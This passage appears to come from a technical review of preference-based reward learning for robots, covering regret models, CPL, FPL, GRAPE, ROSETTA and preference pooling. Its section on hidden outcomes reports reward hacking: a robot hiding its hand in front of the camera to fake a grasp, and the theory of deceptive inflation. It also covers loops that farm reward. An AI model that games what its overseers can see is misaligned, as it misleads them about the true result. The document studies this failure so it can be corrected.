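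Comparisons between clips of equal length do not fully determine the scores, because adding the same number to every step's score leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. Suppose the fitted scores are 1.5 too high, so that a step towards the goal earns 1.5 points and a step away loses 0.5. A robot can then gain 1 point every two steps by pacing back and forth indefinitely, and reaching the goal would end these gains. If the scores are too low, every step loses points, and the best policy may be to end the attempt as soon as possible, even by failing.

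Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 training runs on 90 small grid worlds. They looked at whether the most rewarding loop, a path that returns to its starting point, had a positive or negative total reward. Treating advantage as reward changed performance in 75 runs, and the sign of that total predicted the direction of the change in 73 of them. Including clips that continue after the task has ended, with zero reward for each extra step, partly corrected the scores.

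A related error is to reward a robot for preparing to do something. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about work by Christiano and colleagues, reports that Atari agents trained on human choices learned to value oxygen in a submarine game and to anticipate points in Pong. People had apparently favoured clips in which good things were about to happen.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves with a three-state example that this can go badly wrong. In a delivery-robot version of the example, handing over a parcel earns a large reward, but the robot then has a long drive back for the next one. Standing at the customer's door with a parcel gives a reward of −1 per step and is useful only because a delivery can follow. People will still prefer a clip that ends at the door to one that ends on the road. If the system assumes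 that people chose the clip with more reward, the best policy under the reward it learns is to reach the door and stay there, which is the worst possible policy by the customer's standards.

This conclusion is harsher than the one Knox and colleagues reached, partly because the learned reward in the proof is assigned to situations, so the robot collects it for every moment at the door. Waiting there would score poorly under an advantage, which rates actions. The proof covers only this small example, but Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem wherever rewards are rare and the robot can linger in the situations that lead up to them.

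### Contrastive preference learning

If choices reveal which actions were good, the system may not need a reward function. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method, CPL, that learns a policy directly from regret-based choices.

CPL uses a version of reinforcement learning in which the policy also earns a bonus for keeping its actions varied, with a weight of $\alpha$. In this setting the optimal policy and the optimal advantage determine each other exactly:

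$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a\mid s)$$

The best actions are the most probable ones, and an action's probability falls as its advantage does. The regret model says that people choose according to the sum of advantages along a clip, so Hejna and colleagues replace each advantage with the log-probability of the action. Leaving out the discounting of later steps, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\alpha\sum_{t\in y_w}\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t) \;-\; \alpha\sum_{t\in y_l}\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\right)\right]$$

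where $y_w$ is the chosen clip and $y_l$ the rejected one. Suppose a policy gives a probability of 80% to each of the three steps the first robot took and 20% to each of the second robot's. With $\alpha=1$, the loss formula then predicts a 98% chance that a person prefers the first clip. With $\alpha=0.1$ it predicts 60%, and training has more reason to keep widening the gap.

The probabilities of all actions in a situation must add up to one, so training cannot add a constant to every score, and the problem of the robot that paces back and forth to avoid finishing does not arise. The two clips can also start in different places, because regret compares each clip with the best that was possible from its own start. This would reduce the work of resetting physical scenes, provided that people really do account for different starting points when they judge. DPO is the special case in which each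 clip is a single action and both start from the same situation.

With limited data, many policies fit the choices equally well, including some that favour actions that do not appear in the data. Hejna and colleagues therefore give the rejected clip less weight in the loss, which favours policies that stay close to the recorded behaviour.

"Contrastive Preference Learning" tested its method, CPL, on six simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer, using recordings from policies that succeeded about half the time. The main competitor fitted a reward model and then ran reinforcement learning on the same recordings. With one comparison for every two clips and direct access to object positions, CPL did better than earlier methods on five of the six tasks. With camera images and the same sparse comparisons, CPL and the main competitor did about equally well, but CPL trained 1.6 times faster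 and needed less than a quarter as many parameters.

But a computer generated the choices in those tests from regret, just as CPL assumes. Results were mixed on four datasets of simulated walking and hopping with 100 or 500 real human choices. CPL scored 109 on one hopping dataset, where the next best method scored 89, but only 48 on one walking dataset, where the best scored 77. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walking choices did not follow regret, because they came from a single person applying rules planned in advance. CPL also needs the probability of every action, which is hard to compute for the many VLAs that generate motion by flow matching.

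Another option is to teach people to choose the way the algorithm expects. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, trained participants to calculate either the return or the regret of a clip in the delivery game. Both groups' choices moved towards the model they had learned, and the regret group's choices led to near-optimal policies more often than those of an untrained group. When the researchers trained people in one game and collected their choices in another, return training carried over but regret training did not. Participants in the regret group reported more difficulty concentrating, and the researchers think that regret training followed by a new game was too tiring. A robotics company would also have to train people on one task and collect their choices on another, since it would be asking for preferences because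 nobody had written down the reward for the real task.

### What people believe about the robot

To judge regret, people need to know what the best behaviour would have been, and they can be wrong. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot on a grid that should reach some treasure quickly. In one clip the robot steps left, away from the treasure, and in the other it takes two steps towards the treasure. A person who believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will sensibly choose the first clip. If the grid does not wrap and the system assumes the person knows this, it will conclude that they want the robot at the left edge.

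Marklund and Van Roy instead add the person's own estimate of the future to the return:

$$\text{score}(y) = R(y) + V(s_T)$$

The system learns the reward and the estimate $V$ together, without assuming that $V$ is accurate. For the two robots that started 5 steps from the goal, a well-informed person's scores are −5 and −11, which still differ by 6. A misinformed person's scores would be different, but the mistake would affect $V$ but not the reward. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under certain consistency conditions, the reward learned this way matches what the person wants.

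People's choices can also reflect their beliefs about what the robot can do. Someone may prefer that a bag of chips be held by its edges but doubt that this arm can do it without dropping the bag, so they might choose the video of the squeeze. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) uses as its main illustration a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. If a labeller prefers it because they assume the car will drive perfectly, their feedback may train a less capable car to take the cliff road and fall off.

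Their model keeps the form of the regret model but replaces the optimal advantage with the advantage under the policy that the labeller imagines the robot will follow. In a simulated grid with cliffs, they varied both how often the agent moved at random and how often the synthetic labeller assumed it did. When the agent moved at random half the time, labels from a labeller that assumed flawless control led to an average return of −8.45, compared with −7.36 when the labeller assumed the true error rate. Accurate beliefs usually led to the best returns, but at an error rate of 10%, assuming flawless control led to an average return of 3.11, compared with 1.47 for the accurate belief.

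Dandekar and colleagues then ran a study to find out whether beliefs about a car's ability change real people's choices. They randomly assigned participants to three groups:

- one group watched a simulated car obey the traffic laws and overtake a slower car safely;
- another watched the car drift across lanes and crash into obstacles;
- a control group watched neither video.

Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos. Both cars in a pair drove legally along the same route for the same length of time, but one drove faster and left less room for error. The researchers collected data from 259 people, removed those who failed attention checks, and balanced the groups at 46 each. They analysed only the answers given with extremely high confidence.

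Participants judged the same set of clips, but those who had seen a single video of the car crashing favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen it drive competently (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and the control group did not differ significantly from either of the others. When asked which skills the car still needed to learn, those who had seen the crash expressed more concern about its safety. This supports the explanation that the video changed their beliefs about the car, but doesn't rule out that the crash made them warier of fast driving in general.

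Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labellers typical behaviour from the current policy before asking for preferences. The sample has to be representative, because leaving out the robot's failures would also bias the labels.

### When the camera hides the outcome

Even a person with accurate beliefs about the robot can judge only what the video shows. In 2017, OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. People watched it through a single camera, and the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object. This looked like a grasp, so people approved of it, although the hand held nothing.

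From that camera angle, a hand in front of the object and a hand around it looked similar. People approved of both, and training reinforced whatever they approved of, so this could happen without the robot having any notion of fooling people. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a general theory of such cases. The person sees only an observation $O(y)$ of what happened in trajectory $y$, such as a video. From this they form a belief $B$ about which trajectories $y'$ could have produced it, and they judge the average return under that belief:

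$$G_{\mathrm{obs}}(y) = \sum_{y'} B\big(y'\mid O(y)\big)\,R(y')$$

Standard RLHF treats $G_{\mathrm{obs}}$ as the true return $R$, so it trains the policy to produce trajectories that look good. Lang and colleagues define two ways the resulting policy can be worse than the optimal policy. In deceptive inflation, it leads people to overestimate its return more, on average, than the optimal policy would, and so achieves a higher apparent return. In overjustification, it leads people to underestimate its return less than the optimal policy would, but what it does to achieve this lowers the true return.

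Both can happen to a robot that packs a bag of chips into an opaque lunch box. Whole chips are worth 10 to the user and crushed chips are worth nothing. The robot can hold the bag by its edges in full view of the camera. This keeps the chips whole, but the extra time subtracts 2, for a return of 8. Or it can grab the bag quickly behind the open lid, where its fingers are hidden from the camera. The quick grip crushes the chips nine times out of ten, so its average return is 1.

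| Situation | Careful grip: true / apparent return | Quick grip: true / apparent return | What RLHF favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user trusts a quick grip that usually crushes the chips | 8 / 8 | 1 / 9 | Quick grip (deceptive inflation) |
| The user distrusts a quick grip that is now safe | 8 / 8 | 10 / 6 | Careful grip (overjustification) |

In the first situation, the user sees a neatly closed box and thinks there is a 90% chance that the chips are whole. The quick grip appears to be worth 9, and RLHF favours it over the slow one as long as the user's confidence stays above 80%. In the second, engineers have fitted a softer gripper that makes the quick grip safe, but the user has often found crushed chips in the past and puts the chance of whole chips at only 60%. RLHF now favours the slow grip because the user can see it working.

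Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF prefers a suboptimal policy to the truly optimal one, the preferred policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that a given trajectory always produces the same observation. The argument also applies to DPO, because removing the separate reward model doesn't give the person a better view.

To correct for what the user cannot see, the system would have to know what the user believes on seeing each video, and even that may not be enough. If every video ends with a closed box and the user always thinks there is a 90% chance that the chips inside are whole, the system can learn only the average $0.9\times\text{whole}+0.1\times\text{crushed}$ from the user's choices. An average of 9 could mean that whole chips are worth 10 and crushed chips 0, or that whole chips are worth 5 and crushed chips 45, in which case the robot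 should crush the chips on purpose.

In four small tests with simulated users and software assistants, Lang and colleagues gave the learning system the correct model of the user's beliefs. The system found the best policy in three tests, though the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck. Standard RLHF found it in none. They also suggest combining judgements that take little effort and rely on a partial view with some that take more effort and rely on a full view, which for the lunch boxes would mean opening a few of them.

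### Force, touch and later damage

A second camera would have exposed the false grasp, but cameras can't capture some of what matters in physical work, most clearly force. A soft bag changes shape when a gripper squeezes it, but a ceramic cup looks the same whether the grip is gentle or about to break it. A person peeling an apple by hand feels the fruit's resistance, while someone watching a recording of a robot arm peeling one has to guess at it.

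Touch also tells people whether a surface is slippery or hot, whether a screw has caught its thread, and whether a plug is all the way in. Videos of a loose plug and a secure one can be identical. If the robot has sensors for these things, its policy can react to differences that the judge never sees. Whether the reward model has enough sensor data to score behaviour correctly is a separate question.

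Other consequences appear only after the video has ended. An apple may show no mark when the robot puts it down and have a brown bruise the next day. A hard landing can leave a hairline crack in a plate, and repeated strain can wear out the robot's joints. The regret model accounts for what happens after a clip through the value of the clip's final situation, but the person has to estimate that value. Someone who can't see the bruise forming will value the apple as if it were sound.

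Engineers could show a graph of grip force beside the video, much as researchers at OpenAI added lines to show depth. Delayed damage is harder to handle because someone has to inspect the apple later before saying which attempt was better. That adds another day to an already slow process.

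## Reducing a judgement of behaviour to one number

A person comparing two videos has to give one answer, even if they can see everything that matters in both. RLHF assumes that this answer sums up speed, care, hygiene and completion, so that one learned score can represent all of them.

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes two videos that are hard to compare using one number. A robot has to use a spatula to move a piece of toast from a tray to a plate. In one video it picks up the toast with its gripper fingers, which is unhygienic. In the other it uses the spatula but drops the toast.

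Suppose a robot uses a spatula but drops the toast in one attempt, and delivers the toast with its fingers in another. If annotators split evenly between the two, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when both attempts have the same return. The annotators may all agree that the spatula is cleaner and that the toast shouldn't fall, but their choices record neither fact. Easier pairs could provide this information, such as two attempts that both deliver the toast, one with the spatula and one with the fingers. A reward model that gives a single score can therefore learn that both mistakes are bad. However, it learns this most easily from pairs that differ in one respect, and a robot that is still learning tends to make several mistakes at once. An even split may also occur because users want different things, and collecting more labels won't resolve that.

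### What a weighted sum cannot choose

The usual way to combine several criteria is to give each one a weight and add up the results. Say that each attempt gets a score from 0 to 1 for hygiene and another for care, and that the robot has three options:

| | Hygiene | Care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spatula only; the toast breaks | 1 | 0 |
| Fingers only; the toast arrives whole | 0 | 1 |
| Spatula, steadied with one finger; the toast loses a corner | 0.4 | 0.4 |

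With a weight of $w$ on hygiene and $1-w$ on care, the three options total $w$, $1-w$ and $0.4$. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is always at least 0.5, so the third option never has the highest total. A user might well want it, since each of the others fails completely on either hygiene or care.

If the compromise scored 0.6 on both criteria, any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6 would pick it. A weighting can pick an option only if no random mixture of the other options does better on every criterion. Tossing a coin between the first two options gives an average of 0.5 on each criterion, which beats the compromise's 0.4. That would be fine if the user cared only about averages over many breakfasts, but each piece of toast would be either broken or handled.

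The problem here comes from adding the scores, and a different formula can avoid it while still producing one number. If each attempt receives the score of its worst criterion, the results are 0, 0 and 0.4, and the compromise scores highest. A reward model is a flexible neural network, so with enough comparisons it could learn a rule like this one.

A single number cannot represent preferences that form a cycle. Suppose a person prefers whichever attempt is better on most of three criteria, and three attempts score (3, 2, 1), (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 3) for speed, care and hygiene. The second beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third, so no set of returns can reproduce the person's choices. Some criteria, such as never pointing a knife at someone, also shouldn't be traded off against others.

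### Freeform Preference Learning

Torne and colleagues ask annotators for a separate choice on each criterion. In their method, Freeform Preference Learning (FPL), an annotator watches two complete attempts side by side and types in how they differ, such as in "speed" or "hygiene". Each of these is a preference axis. The annotator then picks the better attempt on each axis or marks the two as equal, in which case the system drops that label.

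Let $c_k$ be the text of axis $k$, and let $y_w^k$ and $y_l^k$ be the attempts that won and lost on it. The reward model minimises the usual loss, added up over the axes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FPL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\sigma\big(R(y_w^k\mid c_k)-R(y_l^k\mid c_k)\big)\right]$$

In the toast example, the spatula attempt is judged more hygienic and the finger attempt better plated. These judgements train separate scores, so they no longer cancel each other out.

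A single vision-language model with 4 billion parameters produces all the scores. It receives a question such as "What is the score for hygiene?", followed by images from two cameras, sampled throughout the attempt. It scores each moment based on everything up to that point, and the return is the sum of these scores. Because the axis is named in text, one annotator's "fast" and another's "speed" can train the same judgement.

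The policy also receives the axes separately. Engineers choose a representative set, five of them for the toast, and the reward model scores every recorded attempt on each. They rescale the scores so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Then they fine-tune a VLA, π0.5, to imitate all the recordings, good and bad, with each attempt's scores written into its instruction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{policy}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\log\pi\big(a_t\mid s_t,\,c_1,R(y\mid c_1),\dots,c_K,R(y\mid c_K)\big)\right]$$

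An attempt that produced dirty toast might carry the text "speed: 0.5, hygiene: -2.1". The VLA learns what robots did in attempts with those scores, and at run time an operator asks for high scores. RECAP uses its single "positive" marker in a similar way. The robot then makes new attempts, annotators label them, and training repeats.

Because the scores do not have to be added up, an operator could in principle request the compromise that no weighted sum picks, provided the recordings contain attempts like it. Someone still has to decide the trade-off, but in FPL it is whoever sets the target scores rather than the annotator. Torne and colleagues leave choosing those targets automatically to future work.

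### Results on real robots

Torne and colleagues tested FPL on a real robot arm, with 20 attempts per method on each task. The main baselines learned from one overall preference per pair of videos and trained their policies the same way as FPL. One version got as many video pairs as FPL, and another got about as many labels. Collecting that many labels was too expensive for the shorts task, so there the second version got more annotation time than FPL instead. Another method, filtered imitation, copies the original demonstrations and the robot's own successful attempts.

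| Success rate | Table setting | Toast | Folding shorts | Cube in bowl | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Filtered imitation | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| Overall preference, same pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| Overall preference, same labels | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| FPL | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

FPL's average is 38 percentage points above the next best. The toast result is the most informative. Nearly 1,500 overall judgements produced only two successes in 20 attempts, while a similar number of judgements on separate axes produced 14, so a shortage of labels can't explain the gap.

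The cube task favours FPL. The robot had to put a cube into one of three bowls, and the operator requested a bowl by setting a high score on that bowl's axis. A policy with one overall score has no input that distinguishes the three bowls, and the competitors did roughly as well as random placement would. Without this task, FPL still has a large lead of 33 points over the next best average.

The experiment was also only partly "freeform". The researchers fixed the axes in advance for three of the four tasks, and annotators named their own only for the toast task. For that task, the annotators labelled 295 pairs and gave 1,477 judgements under 41 labels. Many of the labels were synonyms, and the researchers sorted them into six topics. The most common were plating quality, hygiene and speed.

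Each label took 1.85 times longer to collect with overall preferences than with FPL, because an FPL annotator gives several judgements after watching one pair of videos. At about five labels per pair, an FPL annotator spends roughly 2.7 times as long on each pair, but FPL needs fewer pairs and therefore fewer physical attempts.

### How much of the gain comes from the axes

The simulated experiments include two competing methods that Torne and colleagues did not run on the real arm. "Averaged axes" averages the scores from FPL's own reward model and gives attempts with a high average more weight during imitation. "Advantage conditioning" is a version of RECAP trained on success and failure.

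In the first task, the robot must put bread and a can into the right boxes, in the right order, without dropping them. In the second, it must quickly place a nut on the right-hand peg of two. The last column shows results for the same policies when the nut should go on the left-hand peg instead. Throughput rises with both success and speed.

| | Rearranging objects (success) | Right peg (throughput) | Left peg (throughput) |
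| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | 0.04 ± 0.02 | 0.71 ± 0.07 | 0.25 ± 0.14 |
| Filtered imitation | 0.09 ± 0.05 | 0.71 ± 0.02 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Averaged axes | 0.18 ± 0.08 | 0.83 ± 0.08 | 0.09 ± 0.06 |
| Advantage conditioning | 0.17 ± 0.06 | 0.75 ± 0.12 | 0.08 ± 0.04 |
| Overall preference, same pairs | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 0.67 ± 0.08 | 0.78 ± 0.01 |
| Overall preference, same labels | 0.79 ± 0.06 | 0.73 ± 0.05 | 0.74 ± 0.05 |
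| FPL | 0.84 ± 0.09 | 1.19 ± 0.01 | 1.24 ± 0.01 |

On the first task, FPL barely beat overall preferences with the same number of labels. Their error ranges overlap, and each figure comes from only three training runs. Averaging the axes worked far worse than either, even though it used the same detailed judgements as FPL. So on this task, how the policy was trained mattered much more than the number of axes. A policy that received one overall score as an input succeeded about four times as often as one trained on a weighted average of five axes.

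Unlike FPL, that competitor averages the scores and also uses a different training method, which never gives the scores to the policy as input. The result therefore doesn't prove that averaging ruins the information. An experiment could isolate the effect of averaging by giving the policy the average of the axis scores as an input. Until someone runs it, the harm done by averaging alone is unknown.

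The peg task gives better evidence for separate axes. The demonstrations included fast and slow placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. FPL combined speed with the right peg, taking about 253 time steps, against more than 390 for either version of overall preferences. All three succeeded in 89% to 100% of attempts, so FPL's advantage was mostly speed. The overall-preference policies also put the nut on the left peg in at least 96% of attempts when asked, but again slowly. None of these simulated tests involved free text. The reward model had one fixed output per axis and used positions from the simulator instead of camera images.

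### Judging separately, then adding

A weighted sum of axes can also work well. In *MAPL*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run at a requested speed over flat ground, hills, stairs and obstacles. A language model, standing in for human annotators, compared pairs of runs on speed tracking, stability and smoothness, with a separate prompt for each. The reward model learned three scores, which the researchers added using weights they set by hand. The weights were 1.5, 1.0 and 0.1 on easy ground, with the last raised to 0.25 for stairs and obstacles.

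The resulting policies tracked speed at least as well as policies trained on an expert's hand-written reward. Using all three axes gave nearly twice the reward of using the best two. The exact weights mattered little as long as speed and stability had more weight than smoothness. This is an easy case for a weighted sum because the criteria mostly support one another, since a robot that stumbles can't hold its speed.

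The language model ranked 63% of pairs correctly when asked for one overall judgement, and 88% for speed, 76% for stability and 98% for smoothness when asked about each separately. These percentages aren't quite comparable, because Chen and colleagues checked the overall judgement against the full expert reward and each separate judgement against only its own part. With a single prompt asking for all three rankings, which is a fairer comparison, the model scored 67%, 67% and 98%. Using separate prompts, each asked several times, improved accuracy on speed and stability but not on smoothness.

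### Asking for two things at once

Separating the axes is useful only if a robot can satisfy several at once. *TacStyle* (2026), a study of robots that work by touch, covers one axis at a time and lists combined requests, such as "wipe firmly but slowly", as an open problem.

*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests this and related skills on 312 simulated tasks. Each preference is a written instruction about how to do the task, such as holding a mug by its handle or keeping away from the stove. Without special training, current VLAs mostly ignored these instructions. The strongest, π0.5, completed nearly every task that came with a preference about motion or technique, but its satisfaction score was about 25%. Training on demonstrations raised its satisfaction score across all preferences to 82%.

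Combining preferences was much harder. After π0.5 had learned two preferences separately, it satisfied both in 25% of attempts, compared with 58% on the conditions it had trained on. Li and colleagues also tested the reverse. They trained the policy on preferences A and B together and on A alone, then asked for B alone. The policy completed the task in 37.5% of attempts but never satisfied B. It had learned the combination as a single behaviour, with no separate part for B.

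When a preference made the task impossible as stated, the robot did the task in 33% of attempts, followed the preference in 29%, and managed neither in the rest. Real users will make contradictory requests without noticing, so doing neither is a serious failure. FPL's success with the fast right-hand peg is more encouraging, but it involved two axes in a very simple scene, and the training was designed to separate them.

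### Splitting a task into stages

A judgement can also be divided into scores for successive stages of a task. Moving toast involves sliding the spatula under it, lifting it, carrying it and setting it down, and scoring each stage shows where an attempt went wrong.

An early example for VLAs is Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*. A person names an objective, such as safety or efficiency, and software does almost everything else. A vision-language model splits the task into stages, for example grasping a grape, moving it over a plate and putting it down. Other vision models mark the important points in each stage, and GPT-4o writes a cost function for each, penalising collisions or long paths. If stage $i$ has cost $C_i$, the attempt gets

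$$R_{\mathrm{ext}} = \prod_i e^{-C_i} = e^{-\sum_i C_i}$$

As the right-hand side shows, the product ranks attempts in the same order as the sum of the costs, and a collision in the first stage counts no more than one in the last. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless present the product as an alternative to a plain sum, meant to reflect how a bad early stage spoils later ones.

The system then combines this score with two others in a sum with fixed weights, so the stages are still reduced to one number. The other two scores are the probability the policy assigned to the attempt and whether the attempt succeeded. The highest- and lowest-scoring of five attempts at a task form a preference pair, without any person comparing videos. A version of DPO then trains the policy on these pairs, using whole trajectories.

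In 300 attempts at 30 real tasks, a VLA trained with GRAPE succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 39% for the same VLA with ordinary DPO and 32% with imitation alone. In a simulated ablation, removing the stage costs lowered average success from 43% to 37%, so they helped but account for only part of the improvement.

The choice of objective mattered too, as these results from the real arm show:

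| | Collision rate | Steps | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 53% | 142 | 35% |
| GRAPE, for safety | 30% | 146 | 54% |
| GRAPE, for efficiency | 58% | 126 | 52% |
| GRAPE, for task completion | 39% | 132 | 58% |

The efficient robot collided more often than the one it started from. Each row is a separately trained policy, so a user who wants a different balance has to wait for more training. With FPL, the user changes the numbers in the instruction instead.

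A stage description may also fail to match what the robot does. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (Wulff, Tavella and colleagues, 2026) adapts GRAPE's training loop to this problem. The robot describes its next step, such as moving the green circle towards the green star, and a separate model scores how well the description fits the scene and the motion. Training on the best and worst descriptions gave results comparable to ordinary supervised training, so the method is more useful for saving on labels than for improving behaviour.

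### Turning spoken requests into staged rewards

GRAPE's user picks an objective before training. ROSETTA, a system from 2025, lets the user watch the robot and say what should change. Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, in *ROSETTA*, describe three steps:

1. GPT-4o works out what the request means, using images of the last attempt and the user's earlier requests. "Actually red" might become an instruction to put the red cube at the bottom of the stack instead of the purple one.
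2. GPT-4o divides the new goal into stages, each with a single outcome that earns a reward.
3. Another language model, o1-mini, turns the plan into reward code, checks it against a list of common mistakes, and produces several versions.

Reinforcement learning then trains policies on up to three versions in a simulator, and the user picks the best video. GPT-4o chooses the stages, which users never see, and users can only accept or reject the result.

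The researchers collected 116 requests in 35 conversations of two to four requests each. Users were more satisfied with the new behaviour after 86% of requests, and the policies had an average success rate of 87%. The success rate is weaker evidence because the generated code also defines what counts as success. A policy can therefore score perfectly on a goal the user never asked for, which happened when the system mostly ignored an oddly worded request and reused the old reward.

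ROSETTA did better than two earlier systems that write reward code, except on requests that only corrected how the robot performed the same task, where all three did similarly well. The earlier systems were built to refine a fixed goal over several rounds, but in this comparison they got only one. Without the staging step, satisfaction scores fell by 22%. Policies for stacking and arranging cubes transferred to a real arm, succeeding 72.5% of the time after the first request and 80% after the second.

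*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that reward code works best when a task breaks into explicit subgoals and the program can read the relevant facts about the scene. Otherwise, the difficulty shifts from predicting rewards to dividing the task, designing features and getting reliable measurements. ROSETTA's code can look up a cube's position in a simulator, but it would need another source to determine whether toast is crumbling.

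Dividing by stage also leaves trade-offs within each stage. Fingers and a spatula can both lift the toast, and hygiene depends on what touched it at any point. Srivastava and colleagues largely avoided such conflicts by telling annotators not to ask for several goals at once.

One conflict still arose, when a user wanted the robot to push a ball along the table to a spot beside a bin instead of picking it up. The generated reward penalized opening the gripper, but the bonus for getting the ball to the spot was larger, so the policies with high success rates picked the ball up and placed it there. The user chose a video in which the robot pushed the ball gently but never got it to the target, although that policy's success rate, as measured by the reward code, was zero.

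## Preferences that differ between people and change over time

RLHF was designed around one person's judgement, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that engineers almost always train the reward model on labels from many people. This assumes that everyone's labels describe the same reward and that the reward will still apply when the robot is in use.

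### What pooling does to a minority

Suppose 70% of users want a household robot to keep its distance and 30% want it close. If they always choose the behaviour they prefer, distance wins 70% of the comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry model fits a reward gap of $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$ between the two behaviours. It would fit the same gap if every user picked distance 70% of the time. Pooled labels therefore can't distinguish users who disagree with each other from users who share a weak preference.

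Optimisation then amplifies the mild gap. If the starting policy chooses each behaviour half the time, the best policy keeps its distance in 70% of encounters with $\beta = 1$ and 97% with $\beta = 0.25$. With no KL penalty, it keeps its distance from everyone. Optimising less doesn't help much, because the robot has to know who the person in front of it is. If it keeps its distance in a random 70% of encounters, it does what that person wants only 58% of the time ($0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3$).

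Pooling also discards how strongly people prefer one option. Suppose the majority's reward is 2 points higher for distance, and the reward of the minority, who are hard of hearing, is 8 points higher for closeness. The average over users favours closeness by 1 point. But each comparison counts equally, however strong the preference, so distance wins about 62% of the pooled comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) identifies the average reward over types of user as the natural target for a shared policy, and proposes an approximate training method for it that needs at least two labels from the same person.

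With more than two options, pooled RLHF behaves like a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option a point for each rival ranked below it on each ballot. Suppose 55% of users rank the distances far, middle, near, and 45% rank them middle, near, far. Middle gets the highest score, although most users prefer far. That may be a reasonable compromise, but nobody chose the voting rule. Simple reward models can do worse. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports earlier proofs that a reward built as a weighted sum of features, even when optimally trained, can rank one option above another that everyone prefers to it.

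### One policy, one each, or a few

A company that wants to keep one policy can change what the policy optimises. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a max-min objective, which maximises the score of the worst-off group. Suppose both groups in the first example score their favourite distance 1, the opposite 0 and a middle distance 0.6. Staying far away still has the highest average score, 0.7 against 0.6 for the middle distance, but max-min selects the middle distance. This leaves everyone somewhat dissatisfied, whereas a robot that could tell people apart would have satisfied them all.

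A separate policy for each user is attractive because a policy trained on pooled preferences can suit many people badly. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a chatbot trained this way is wrong in several respects at once for someone with minority tastes in each of them. For a robot, if 70% of people share the majority preference on each of distance, speed and noise, and the three preferences are independent, following the majority on all three fully suits only 34% of users.

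Personal tuning is practical when there are few parameters to set. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, 11 people used a thumbstick to set four parameters of a powered hip exoskeleton as they walked. The paper also cites a study of ankle exoskeletons in which people reliably found the setting they preferred, even though they could not see the settings. A neural network policy has far too many parameters to tune this way. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that there is rarely enough data to fit a separate model to each user, so researchers describe each person by a few numbers in a space that all users share.

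Another option is a single policy that takes the user's preference as an input. *TacStyle* does this for touch, and its users can make relative requests such as "more gently than before". But the policy has to apply the preference in places it hasn't seen, such as each new customer's kitchen. Li and colleagues found that the satisfaction score of their fine-tuned VLA fell from 82% to 28% when the tasks and preferences stayed the same but the layout of objects was unfamiliar.

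### PREC: a policy for each group

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, propose a middle course called PREC. Each user labels a small set of recorded clips as good or bad, without comparing them, and different users see different clips. The company decides in advance how many groups, $K$, it is willing to support. Training then goes as follows:

1. PREC sets the labels aside and trains an encoder on everyone's clips. The encoder turns each situation and action into 128 numbers, from which a second network must predict how the situation will change. Mislabelled clips can't affect this step. The encoder is then frozen.
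2. Each group gets a small reward model that reads the encoder's output. The average reward over a clip, passed through the logistic function, gives the probability that a member of the group calls the clip good.
3. PREC calculates how probable each user's labels are under each group's reward model, and assigns the user to the group that explains them best.
4. Each reward model trains again on its own group's labels. It also gives everyone else's labels a weight of 0.05, so that a group with very few members doesn't overfit.
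5. After eight rounds of steps 3 and 4, each reward model scores all the recordings, and offline reinforcement learning trains one policy per group.

Small differences between reward models compound quickly in step 3. If one model gives each of a user's labels a probability of 0.8 and another gives each 0.6, then after ten labels the first model's group is about 18 times as likely as the second's, because $(0.8/0.6)^{10} \approx 18$. Kim and colleagues prove that alternating steps 3 and 4 never lowers the objective they optimise, so training converges, but it may not find the right groups.

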